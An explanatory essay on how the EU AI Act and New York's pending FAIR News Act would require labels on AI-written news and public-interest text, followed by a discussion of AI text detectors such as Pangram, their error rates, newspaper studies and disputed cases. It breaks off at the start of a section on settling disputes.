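Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required a label on some AI text that informs the public, so a Swedish member of parliament who publishes AI-written text may now have to label it. New York's legislature has passed a bill that covers only news media, and the governor has yet to sign or veto it. Both measures include an exemption based on human involvement. The EU's requires a person to check the text, while New York's requires a person to have written enough of it.

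Article 50(4) binds deployers, the Act's term for those who decide to use AI in their professional work. If a reporter, or a freelancer working under a newspaper's control, uses a chatbot for a story, the newspaper is the deployer. Purely personal use is exempt, so a retired teacher can post chatbot-written text about school closures without a label. A publisher outside the EU has to comply if it directs its AI text to readers in the EU.

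The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but national regulators will probably follow the Commission until the Court rules.

### The four questions in Article 50(4)

1. Did AI generate or manipulate the text?
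2. Did someone publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest?
3. Did a person review it, or did an editor exercise control over it?
4. Does a person or organisation hold editorial responsibility for it?

If the first two answers are yes, the text needs a label unless the last two are also yes. (A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

It is hard to say whether AI has manipulated a text under Article 50(4) when a person wrote it and AI only edited it. The closest guidance is on Article 50(2), which requires companies that provide AI tools to put machine-readable marks in the tools' output. The Commission exempts "standard editing" from that rule, such as correcting grammar or light polishing that doesn't change the meaning, style or intent. It doesn't exempt AI summaries, or paraphrases that change the meaning. If regulators apply the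 same distinction to Article 50(4), spell-checking the councillor's op-ed about library cuts would not count as manipulation, but deleting her "probably" would, because it changes the meaning.

The rules for translation are less clear. The Commission treats translation as standard editing under Article 50(2), but under Article 50(4) it gives a human-reviewed translation as an example of exempt text. This suggests that an unreviewed translation would need a label.

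Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. A letter to one constituent or a ministry's internal memo doesn't count. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety, and any economic or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, but not an AI-generated fantasy novel. It also covers op-eds, because the Commission counts opinions as information.

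### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text based on its content, and does so in practice. A spell-check is not enough, nor is an editorial policy that nobody applies, a review by software, or quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content.

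Several existing practices would fail this test. To find out where a quotation came from, Ebba Busch's team asked the AI tool that had supplied it, so software did the checking. The Quartz reporter with 52 bylines in a day would probably fail too.

The exemption also lapses if AI makes substantial changes after an editor has signed off. For example, if an editor approves a report on a hospital closure and the newspaper's website then adds a three-line AI-generated summary above it, somebody has to review the summary or the paper has to label it.

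Editorial responsibility belongs to whoever has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, whether a person, an editorial board or a company. Their identity and contact details should be easy to find, and the Commission accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place to put them. This is generous, since the Commission rejects terms and conditions as a place for AI labels on the ground that users often don't read them. The label must be visible at the start of the text.

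### Three texts under the EU rule

The first case is the reporter at the planning meeting, whose AI tool dropped a councillor's abstention when it condensed her notes. If her editor, in an EU country, confirms the vote count with the council clerk, queries a sentence and approves the story, the paper doesn't have to label it. Part of the text is AI-generated and a council's decision on sixty homes is a matter of public interest, but the editor has examined the substance and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. The story may still omit the abstention. If the editor had only glanced at the story, the paper would have to label it.

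A health minister might have a chatbot draft a social media post announcing that hospital waiting times have fallen by a fifth. The personal exemption doesn't apply because she is posting as part of her job. In the Commission's closest example, an AI-generated public safety warning needs no label when an official has approved it and the civil protection agency is responsible for it. The minister's post also needs no label if an adviser has checked the figure against the ministry's statistics and the ministry takes responsibility for the post. It does need one if she only skims it before publishing. Readers couldn't tell from an unlabelled post whether she had broken the rule.

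Researchers from Chalmers and Edinburgh Napier complained that no Swedish motion disclosed AI use. That may change little next year, because even if the rule covers motions, members of parliament could probably also submit an AI-drafted motion without a label if they had checked it.

In the third case, a company runs a news site for a small town. Software turns council agendas and police bulletins into articles and posts them without anyone reading them first. The company gives its name and address and accepts responsibility, but that satisfies only the fourth question, so every article needs a label. The articles would still need labels even if a second AI system reviewed them and a person then corrected the grammar. The Commission lists almost exactly that arrangement among its examples of inadequate review.

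A newspaper isn't the deployer if it prints an agency's AI-written report and has no say in how the agency uses AI. The Commission encourages the newspaper to keep any label the agency attached but can't fine it for printing the report without one. So a publisher that buys supplements from a supplier has little legal reason to ask how the supplier wrote them.

### The code of practice and the fines

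Organisations can show that they comply by joining the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026. Once the Commission judges a code adequate, regulators will focus on whether members follow it, and they may reduce members' fines. Organisations that do not join must prove their compliance some other way. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

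The Commission lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes and professional standards to claim the exemption, and recommends the code's provisions on human review especially to organisations without such standards. A newspaper whose editors already check copy can largely keep its current process, whereas an insurer that publishes health articles would need to set one up. This approach relies on newsrooms following their own standards, which CNET's editors didn't do when they approved dozens of faulty AI articles.

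The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small-town site with a turnover of €400,000 up to €12,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. The Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities, so a government ministry might not be fined at all.

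Anyone can complain to the national regulator, but a reader who suspects an unlabelled article has to guess whether AI wrote it and whether anybody checked it. The publisher knows the answers, and the regulator can ask for evidence. Publishers therefore have a reason to record who reviewed each AI-assisted story and when, although readers will not see those records.

### How New York's bill shrank

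New York's FAIR News Act (Senate bill S.8451) originally dealt with newsroom jobs as much as AI labels. Senator Patricia Fahy introduced it in July 2025, and Nily Rozic sponsored it in the Assembly. According to the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026), the earlier version would have required a human employee with editorial control to review all AI-made news content before publication. It would also have required publishers to tell staff when and how they used AI, and barred them from using it to replace workers.

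Legislators cut all of this in the last days before the vote. The final text, S.8451-B, dates from 1 June 2026 and contains only a duty to tell the public and a new section on enforcement. FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* records that the Senate passed it on 4 June and the Assembly on 5 June. The votes were 53 to 7 and 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

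The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires news media to label anything "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The label must be conspicuous and at the top of the page, or spoken at the start of a recording. The requirement covers anything people can access in New York, so a newspaper in Oregon with a website would have to comply. The Act does not limit the requirement to matters of public interest, so it applies to weather, traffic, sports and entertainment as well as politics.

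However, it applies only to news media. It would almost certainly not cover the governor's own AI-drafted posts, though it might cover a legislator's regular newsletter of local news. State laws on political deepfakes don't fill the gap, because they mostly cover images, audio and video rather than plain text.

### Copyright as the test

The Act exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration from its labeling requirement, and this exemption excludes most of what the Act would otherwise cover.

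US copyright protects only what a human author has created. Clay Calvert, a media law specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, explains in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* (2026) that a work generated entirely by AI therefore has no protection. But the US Copyright Office holds that a writer can use AI as an assistive tool, or include AI-generated material in a larger human work, without losing protection for the whole work. The Office has also said that prompts alone generally don't make someone an author, although a person can earn protection for how she selects, arranges or rewrites the output.

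A story that is mostly AI-written can therefore still qualify for copyright if a person contributed enough creative work. The New York State Broadcasters Association, which opposed the bill, predicted in its *NY Legislative Update* that the effect "may be minimal" because nearly everything that stations broadcast is eligible for copyright.

Because of the exemption, a publisher could ignore the word "substantially" and ask only whether the story has a human author, but that is also hard to decide. Usually nobody rules on a news story's authorship unless the publisher applies to register the copyright or sues someone for copying, so the attorney general would have to argue about copyright to enforce the labelling law. It's also unclear whether "content" means the whole article or only the AI-written part. If it means the whole article, two paragraphs by a reporter might be enough to exempt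 eight written by AI from the label.

The two laws can give opposite results, because the EU asks whether anyone checked the text and New York asks whether anyone wrote it.

| Text | EU | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report, partly condensed by AI, that an editor has checked | No label | No label, if the reporter's own paragraphs make the article copyrightable |
| Politician's AI-drafted post that an adviser has checked | No label | Not covered |
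| Articles on an unattended news site | Label | Label |
| AI story made from a table of crime figures, checked by an editor and printed unchanged | No label | Label |
| AI story that a reporter partly rewrites in her own style but nobody fact-checks | Label | Probably no label |

In the fourth row, an editor who corrected three wrong figures would still gain little under New York's law, because figures are facts and copyright doesn't protect facts. The reporter in the fifth row has done less for her readers, but she has added her own expression. New York's test is a poor way to find the stories most likely to contain errors, even though one concern in the Act's findings is that AI content is often false or misleading.

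The Cleveland Plain Dealer's rewrite desk would be a difficult case. A reporter who sends in her notes has done all the reporting, but copyright protects only her wording and perhaps her choice and order of facts. If the software keeps the facts but rewords and orders them itself, and she approves the draft unchanged, the story may legally have no author.

### An old editorial norm in statute

Newspapers have seldom told readers who drafted or rewrote a story, on the understanding that the paper was responsible for it. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act gives that understanding legal force for AI, so a publisher need not disclose its use if a competent person has checked the text and someone is responsible for it. Some newsrooms had already adopted a similar rule.

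EU law is stricter than the ghostwriting custom it copies. An executive need not disclose that her communications director wrote her op-ed, but the op-ed would need a label in the EU if a chatbot drafted it and neither she nor the newspaper checked it. The difference can be defended because the director would usually have checked the figures before showing her the draft, while a chatbot's draft may not have had any human check. However, if the director also used a chatbot and checked nothing, the executive may not know that the op-ed needs a label.

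Stanley Druckenmiller's column in the Wall Street Journal would probably have needed no label in Europe either, because he knows the bond market and rejected many of the software's suggestions, and the Journal's editors had the final say. It would have needed one only if no one had checked its facts. EU law thus comes close to Paul Gigot's view that a contributor who stands behind his argument need not disclose how he wrote it, but it also requires someone to verify what he wrote.

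New York's exemption protects a different custom, under which writers may use helpers and still call the work their own, and it doesn't require anyone to take responsibility for the text. Neither law requires that readers know the convention, although that knowledge was one of the conditions that made hidden speechwriters tolerable. A reader in Lyon who sees no label would need to know the Commission's guidelines to realize that AI may still have written the article.

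### Objections under the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and courts have long held that it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from election candidates they had criticised. Calvert argues that New York's labelling requirement would face the same strict scrutiny. The state would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to do so.

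Gabe Rottman, a vice president of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the Act would make news organisations adopt the government's preferred message. He argued that requiring a label for only one technology takes a side in a public controversy. That objection seems a little strong for a factual statement about software, but the exemption makes the Act harder to defend. If the label is meant to warn readers about errors, tying it to copyright leaves many unreliable stories unlabelled. The broadcasters add that the Act would penalise accurate stories.

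The legislature also declared "a strong interest in the preservation of human news work". Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but a court may doubt that a notice above an article does much to protect them, particularly because legislators removed the ban on replacing workers.

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written opposing a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them only as the work of concerned parents and taxpayers, and Ohio fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The majority treated leaving out a name as an editorial choice like any other, and held that giving voters extra information was not a good enough reason to make a writer disclose what she would rather omit.

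How someone composed a leaflet is extra information of the same kind. The Court also valued anonymity because it lets an unpopular writer get a fair reading. Ramiro Rosário gave nearly the same reason for not telling his fellow councillors in Porto Alegre that he had used ChatGPT.

The comparison is limited because an AI label doesn't identify anyone, so it can't expose the writer to reprisals, which were a large part of the Court's concern. New York's Act is also aimed at news media, although its definition of news media includes newsletters and websites of any size and might cover a writer like McIntyre who published every week. In 2010, the Court also upheld a requirement that certain election advertisements identify who was responsible for them.

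Press groups worry more about the Act's enforcement than about the label. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction on as little as five days' notice, without proving that anyone suffered harm. The court can also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. These sums are trivial for a large publisher, but an injunction would be more serious. American courts have strongly resisted injunctions against newspapers since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when the Supreme Court overturned one that had shut down a Minneapolis paper.

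Rottman fears that a court could halt publication of anything it considered non-compliant. The Act doesn't clearly allow that. The offence is publishing without a label, so a court would most naturally order the paper to add one. But a paper that believed a human had written its story would then have to print a label it thought false or hold the story while it appealed.

The attorney general can also issue subpoenas. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, objects that this lets the state investigate how reporters gather and write the news. For example, while a paper was looking into the attorney general's campaign donors, his office could demand the drafts and chat logs behind its last story to see whether AI wrote it. Calvert points out that the copyright exemption wouldn't prevent the demand, because the office would need the logs to decide whether the exemption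 applied. New York's shield law gives reporters some protection against revealing their sources, but the paper would still have to pay lawyers to invoke it. The free-speech group FIRE warns that the subpoena power could discourage critical coverage of the officials who hold it.

Broadcasters also object that, under New York's Act, a station could be liable for an AI-written report from a national or foreign supplier even if it didn't know AI was involved. Libel law in many states protects a paper that reprints agency news in good faith, and Article 50(4) places the duty on whoever used the AI. New York's Act has no such provision, so a small station would have to question its suppliers or take the risk. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets.

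### The case for the Act

Supporters say readers can't find out for themselves whether a person or a computer produced the news. In the Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), the unions argue that the public must know this. Fahy says the Act will protect trust in reporting. Calvert doubts this because many people distrusted journalists long before generative AI.

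The announcement also cites a finding that more than 76 per cent of Americans worry about AI stealing or reproducing journalism. The finding is weak support for this bill, since a label doesn't stop anyone from copying an article.

Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild has a better argument, which is that newsrooms can rewrite their AI policies at will. An enforceable minimum would hold them to part of what they promise readers, and it would cover newsrooms without a union contract. The Freelancers Union made a similar point about its own members. Critics like Rottman would rather strengthen bargaining than bring the state into editing, but stronger bargaining would only help unionized staff, not readers of sites that have no staff.

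Supporters call the final bill "legally sound" on the constitutional question. Its brevity helps their case, because legislators dropped the rules on who must review a story, which would have interfered far more with editing, and kept a single factual statement. Supporters can also take some encouragement from a March 2026 ruling in California, where a federal judge refused to block a state law that requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the law as compelled speech. But the judge cautioned that xAI might well win in the end, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the case is on appeal.

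Even a final victory for California would not settle New York's case. A company's description of its product is close to commercial speech, for which courts allow more disclosure rules. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers, which Schleuss took as a hopeful sign. Rottman answers that advertisements and news stories have very different protection.

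### The governor's decision

Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act. On 20 November she vetoed a separate bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users that the AI's answers might be inaccurate. Two legislators had proposed that bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several of their colleagues. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Hochul objected because the warning would apply to every generative AI system regardless of context, including to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual.

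Her reasons apply only partly to the FAIR News Act, which is narrower and covers material that is usually presented as fact. But the act regulates newspapers and broadcasters, and courts protect their freedom from government instruction more strongly than a chatbot company's.

The governor could also sign the Act on condition that legislators change it next year, an arrangement called a chapter amendment. She used it for at least five of the 61 bills she dealt with in November, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). An amendment could define "substantially", protect stations that unknowingly broadcast a supplier's AI copy, or replace the copyright exemption with one for stories that an editor has checked. If she signs on the last possible day without changing the start date, the Act will take effect on 1 March 2027.

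## Finding AI text that nobody declared

If Governor Hochul signs the FAIR News Act, New York's attorney general will need a way to tell which unlabelled articles AI wrote. Editors who ban AI from their opinion pages already have that problem, and some screen submissions with AI detectors. Researchers use the same software to estimate how much undeclared AI text appears in newspapers and scientific journals. Detectors are much better at estimating totals than at identifying individual cases, because researchers can adjust a total for a detector's average error, but that average can't settle whether a particular writer used AI.

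### How a trained detector works

The detector in most of these disputes is Pangram, made by Pangram Labs. It is a language model trained further to classify texts instead of writing them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used an open version, built from a small Llama model, to count AI text on the web. According to Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection*, the company has AI models edit human writing lightly or heavily, then trains the detector on the results. The company knows how much AI went into each example, so training can adjust the detector until its scores match those amounts.

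When someone submits an article, the software divides it into segments, scores each one and combines the results. If an op-ed divides into four equal segments and three of them score as AI, the result is 75 per cent AI. That figure is the share of the text that the software suspects, as the essayist deBoer (2026) points out in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, though many people read it as 75 per cent certainty. Pangram reports its confidence separately. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) stresses that even the share is an output of the detector, not a measurement of what the writer did.

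Newer versions of Pangram also rate how much AI contributed to a text. The table lists the score bands that Pangram (2026) published for version 3.3. It also shows how often, according to the company, an earlier version gave each label to essays that people wrote alone.

| Label | Score | Human-written essays that got this label |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.25 or less | 99.84% |
| Lightly AI-assisted | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 in 700 |
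| Moderately AI-assisted | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 in 7,500 |
| AI | 0.75 or more | 1 in 15,000 |

By these figures, Pangram is about twenty times more likely to mislabel a human essay as "lightly AI-assisted" than as "AI". Counting every text with any trace of AI will therefore produce more errors than counting only fully AI-written texts. The company also acknowledges that the boundaries between its labels aren't exact, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*.

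Another kind of detector measures how predictable a passage is to a language model, on the theory that software picks likelier words than people do. But text from a model's training data is also predictable to it, so a famous article can look like AI writing, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested a passage from her 2019 book, and one detector rated it as machine-written with 98.7 per cent confidence.

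Readers who spot AI text by eye usually look for particular writing habits. Callison-Burch mentions the word "delve", frequent em dashes, ideas in groups of three, and questions that the writer immediately answers. People had all these habits before chatbots did. A trained detector, like the ones that counted AI text in the Swedish and British parliaments, scores the whole passage, so one em dash has little effect on the score. This also makes the result harder to dispute, because nobody can point to the sentence that decided it.

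*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by three of the same researchers, which found that people who often write with ChatGPT can accurately judge AI text by eye. Other readers rarely recognise it. Suspicion spreads quickly online whether or not the people voicing it have any practice at spotting AI text. In 2026, readers decided that a "Modern Love" essay in the New York Times was AI-written. Harrison Dupré noted in *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article* that nothing was proven, and the dispute later turned out to concern AI editing.

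### A summer of American newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran each one through Pangram. It classed 5.2 per cent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed, meaning that some segments looked human and others looked like AI. About 9 per cent of the articles contained some detected AI text. The "mixed" label doesn't show whether, for example, a reporter drafted the story and software added the conclusion, or software drafted it and the reporter added the conclusion.

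The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* has eight authors, four of whom work for Pangram, including its chief executive, Max Spero, and its co-founder Bradley Emi. The company benefits if people trust its detector, so checks on the detector matter. The team ran 1,000 of the articles through a competitor, GPTZero, and the two detectors agreed on 88 per cent of them. Nearly all the disagreements were over articles that Pangram classified as AI and GPTZero classified as human.

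A better check uses articles from before ChatGPT. The team also had nearly 45,000 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, including 5,029 published before December 2022. Pangram flagged five of those earlier pieces, or 0.1 per cent. That is about a hundred times the false positive rate the company reports for news, but far below 9 per cent.

Russell and colleagues detected AI text in 1.7 per cent of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent of articles in smaller ones. When they gave each newspaper equal weight, the averages were 5.0 and 8.5 per cent. The typical small newspaper had AI text in about 3 per cent of its articles. A minority of small newspapers use a great deal of AI, and many use almost none.

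Ownership explains some of that. Boone Newsmedia's papers had the highest rate of any chain, 20.9 per cent. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, had 13.4 per cent, months before the Cleveland newsroom opened its AI rewrite desk. Pangram flagged 81 per cent of Advance's weather reports, for which the company does disclose some AI use.

In the summer of 2025, the detector Pangram flagged 4.56 per cent of opinion pieces at the Times, the Post and the Journal, but only 0.71 per cent of their news articles. The ratio was 6.4 to 1 overall, ten to one at the Post and less than two to one at the Times. Pangram rarely flagged regular columnists. Most of the 219 writers with flagged pieces were occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists, which fits what editors say about how such people produce op-eds. Pangram classified most of the flagged pieces as a mix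 of human and AI text, so the contributors or their aides had probably written parts of them.

The team also followed ten reporters back through their careers, choosing people with at least three flagged articles in the summer sample. It gathered all of their articles that it could find online, 20,132 in total. The detector flagged almost none of the articles from before ChatGPT, but it flagged 15.7 per cent of those from 2023, 36.1 per cent from 2024 and 40.4 per cent from 2025. One reporter reached 90 per cent, and another barely passed 2 per cent. The ten don't represent reporters in general, because the researchers chose them for their flagged articles. But the lack of flags in their earlier work makes it less likely that Pangram was misreading ten unusual prose styles. None of the ten disclosed using AI, and none answered the researchers' emails.

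To see how often newspapers disclose AI use, the researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Seven disclosed it, as did five of 100 in an earlier round. Twelve of the 200 newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two had a ban, and 186 had no public policy. Some of the 193 articles without a disclosure may have involved only light editing, which many newsrooms don't label, so the missing disclosures don't necessarily all breach a rule.

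The team then fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. One article about a newspaper's own history said the paper printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week. Another said that 52 per cent of American women were on Medicaid, when the correct figure was 19 per cent. The difference between the groups is too large to be chance, but AI may not be responsible for all of it. A newspaper that uses software to write its articles may also have nobody to check them, and a rushed reporter there would make mistakes even without AI.

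A reporter can also print AI text without knowing it. The researchers ran long quotations through Pangram separately, and 3.4 per cent of the articles they tested that were labelled as human-written contained a quotation that looked like AI. In one, the reporter had probably received an official's remarks about shade trees at a school as prepared text. The reporter wrote the article herself, but the official may never have said or written the words she quotes.

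### Guest columns and scientific papers

In August 2026, after Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI on his column for the Journal, Reed Albergotti ran a month of guest columns from the Journal, the Post and the Times through Pangram. Of 310 columns, 10 scored above 80 per cent, the level at which he counted a piece as AI, and another 40 scored as partly AI. Of these 50, 21 were in the Journal, 17 in the Post and 12 in the Times. The Post and the Times ban AI writing by contributors, and the Journal's opinion editor is the only one of the three to have defended AI drafting.

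The 50 columns are 16 per cent of the total, several times the 4.56 per cent that Russell and colleagues found a year earlier. Much of the difference could be because Albergotti counted only guest columns, whereas the earlier figure included staff columnists, who rarely use AI.

Scientists rarely declare AI use, even where their publishers allow it. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University analysed 5.2 million papers and read the full text of 75,000 published since 2023. Only 76 of the 75,000 declared that AI had helped with the writing. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that they estimated one paper declared it for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it. Some of those 40 may be false positives, but the detector would have to be wrong nearly every time to explain the whole difference.

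Nearly all the journals permit AI for writing and editing, and 70 per cent have rules on it, which mostly require disclosure. Authors publishing in journals with such rules were no more likely to disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors fear reviewers will think less of their work, and that many don't know how much AI help they need to declare. Newspapers and parliaments that rely on voluntary statements should probably expect similar results.

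### Why most flags can be right and one can be wrong

Suppose that 300 of 10,000 texts are AI-written (3 per cent, close to the share of guest columns that Albergotti counted as AI) and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those 300. The number of wrong flags depends almost entirely on the detector's false positive rate, because the 9,700 human texts far outnumber the AI ones.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
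|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged, out of 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Human texts flagged, out of 9,700 | 97 | 1 |
| All flags | 367 | 271 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 26% | 0.4% |

Even when a detector is right about 99 per cent of human texts, a quarter of the writers it flags did not use AI. With the lower false-positive rate, an editor who accused all 271 would falsely accuse about one person.

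The poorer detector can still give a good estimate of the overall share of AI texts. It flags 3.67 per cent of texts when the true share is 3 per cent. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct this by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share (3.67 − 1 = 2.67) and dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false positive rate (0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89), which gives 3.0 per cent. She still cannot tell which 97 of the 367 flagged writers did not use AI.

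Visokay and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this calculation for the web. They estimated false positives from pages captured before 2022, when there was little AI text, and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. They concluded that 24 per cent of web pages contained AI text by August 2026, and that the share was lower on government sites than on commercial ones.

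If Pangram wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of human-written news articles, as it did with the old opinion pieces, then about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles are mistakes, or one in a hundred. At the three national papers, where Pangram flagged only 0.71 per cent of the news, the same error rate would make about one flag in seven wrong. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence against a Washington Post reporter than against someone at a local paper that publishes a lot of AI text. The 0.1 per cent rate is based on only five wrongly flagged articles, so the true rate could be half or double that.

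Without the mistakes, the opinion figure is about seven times the news figure, up from 6.4 times, because mistakes make up a larger share of the small news figure.

### Outside tests

Pangram says its newest major version, Pangram 4, wrongly flags one human document in 24,000 and catches 99.66 per cent of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Outside researchers have tested an earlier version.

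Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and one free one on about 2,000 human passages and on imitations of them written by four language models. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports that all three commercial tools had false positive rates below 1 per cent, with Pangram's close to zero. Pangram missed 2 to 4 per cent of the AI text, GPTZero up to 2 per cent, and Originality.ai between 10 and 40 per cent. The free detector often did little better than guessing. All the commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words, so checking a single suspicious sentence is of little use.

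Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what share of human texts it will accept being wrongly flagged as AI, say 0.5 per cent, and then compare detectors at that setting. A newspaper that wants to know roughly how many contributors use AI could accept more errors than one that intends to drop those contributors.

Detection results also go out of date. When it released version 3.3 in May 2026, Pangram said that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. Counts of AI text from just before such an update will be too low.

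Mixed text is harder to judge than purely human or purely AI text. In a June 2026 study described by NPR, the detector Pangram correctly identified AI use in 37 of 40 academic papers that combined human and AI writing, and in 37 of 40 where a person had rewritten AI text. It was the most consistent of the four detectors. Six misses in 80 is a low enough rate for estimating how common AI use is, but an individual writer who reworks a chatbot's draft may still go undetected.

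deBoer found a stranger failure. Someone accused him of using AI on an old essay, and Pangram did label the 300-word passage in question 100 per cent AI, with high confidence. He bought a licence and submitted the entire essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram labelled that 100 per cent human, also with high confidence, and when he cut the suspect passage into smaller pieces, those came out human too. The software judges text in segments, so the result probably depends on where the segments begin and end. An accuser who has picked out the worst-looking passage should at least run the whole article.

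Machine translation can also cause detectors to flag human writing as AI text. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 100 articles labelled as human-written into twelve languages, and Pangram flagged 4 of the Spanish versions and 28 of the Japanese ones. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations from what the detector is meant to judge. A columnist who writes in Japanese and uses software to translate her article into English could fairly say that the ideas and original sentences are hers, even if a detector flags the translation.

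Stanford research has suggested that AI detectors sometimes wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language, perhaps because careful, regular English resembles a chatbot's. Pangram says version 3.3 of its detector makes fewer such mistakes. In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (2026), the blogger Whitcomb cites an informal check in which Pangram flagged none of 150 Pan African Review articles from before 2024, but many from later years. This is evidence against the claim that African writers' English triggers the software, although the older articles might have been in its training data. A higher rate of flags among non-native writers doesn't prove bias, because they also use AI more. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reports this pattern among researchers, for whom a chatbot replaces an expensive language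 editor.

### Schnell, Easterly and Alpert

Pangram labelled an August essay in the Washington Post by Santiago Schnell, Dartmouth's provost, 100 per cent AI. Schnell told Albergotti that he had used ChatGPT to refine the essay, which was about cheating at universities, and added that the Post then edited it several times. Schnell, who grew up in Venezuela, also pointed to evidence that AI detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

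Bias can't be the whole explanation, because he agrees that ChatGPT worked on the text. His account differs from the detector's result only on how much it did. A person who asks a chatbot to refine three paragraphs may get most of his sentences back reworded, and he may not notice how many changed if the argument is still his. Or the detector may have overestimated ChatGPT's share. Reading his chat with ChatGPT, if he kept it, would settle this in a few minutes.

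Much less is known about Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency under President Biden. Pangram flagged her 2 August guest essay in the New York Times as AI. She did not reply to Albergotti, and the Times did not comment on the result. One flagged passage ended, "When attackers get in, clean water must still come out." A chatbot or any decent speechwriter could have written that. Former officials often have help with their op-eds, so she might not know whether AI was involved. Her silence proves nothing, since people ignore reporters for many reasons.

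Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, flatly denies using AI. On 25 November 2026 the Times published his essay arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results that rated over 70 per cent of it as probably AI, and Maggie Harrison Dupré got the same result. She then tested several of his other articles from 2026, and most scored above 90 per cent, with a handful at 100. His articles from the 2010s, including one in the Times in 2012, scored as entirely human.

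Alpert told her that he had written the essay himself and knew the paper's rules. He had occasionally accepted spelling and grammar suggestions from his email or word processor. He said his style had changed over two decades, partly through working with many editors, and he suspected that some of the criticism was political.

Several flagged articles are much stronger evidence than one, and an editor would be right to ask the writer about them. But they are weaker evidence than they look. If a detector misjudges one article because of its author's style, it will probably misjudge the next one too. The Martello Journal, a small literary magazine, overlooked this in *We Got Hosed* (2026), which argued that two detectors with tiny error rates were astronomically unlikely to be wrong about all of one contributor's work. That would be true only if the errors were independent.

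The change between Alpert's old articles and his new ones is harder to explain away. His own explanation is possible, since most people write differently after ten years. Pangram's makers might also have trained it on old newspaper articles as examples of human writing, which would make his 2012 piece easy for it to classify as human. Neither seems especially likely, but the published text isn't enough to rule them out.

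### What could settle a dispute

More detector results wouldn't help much, because everyone already knows what the detector reports. Evidence about how the writer worked would be more useful:

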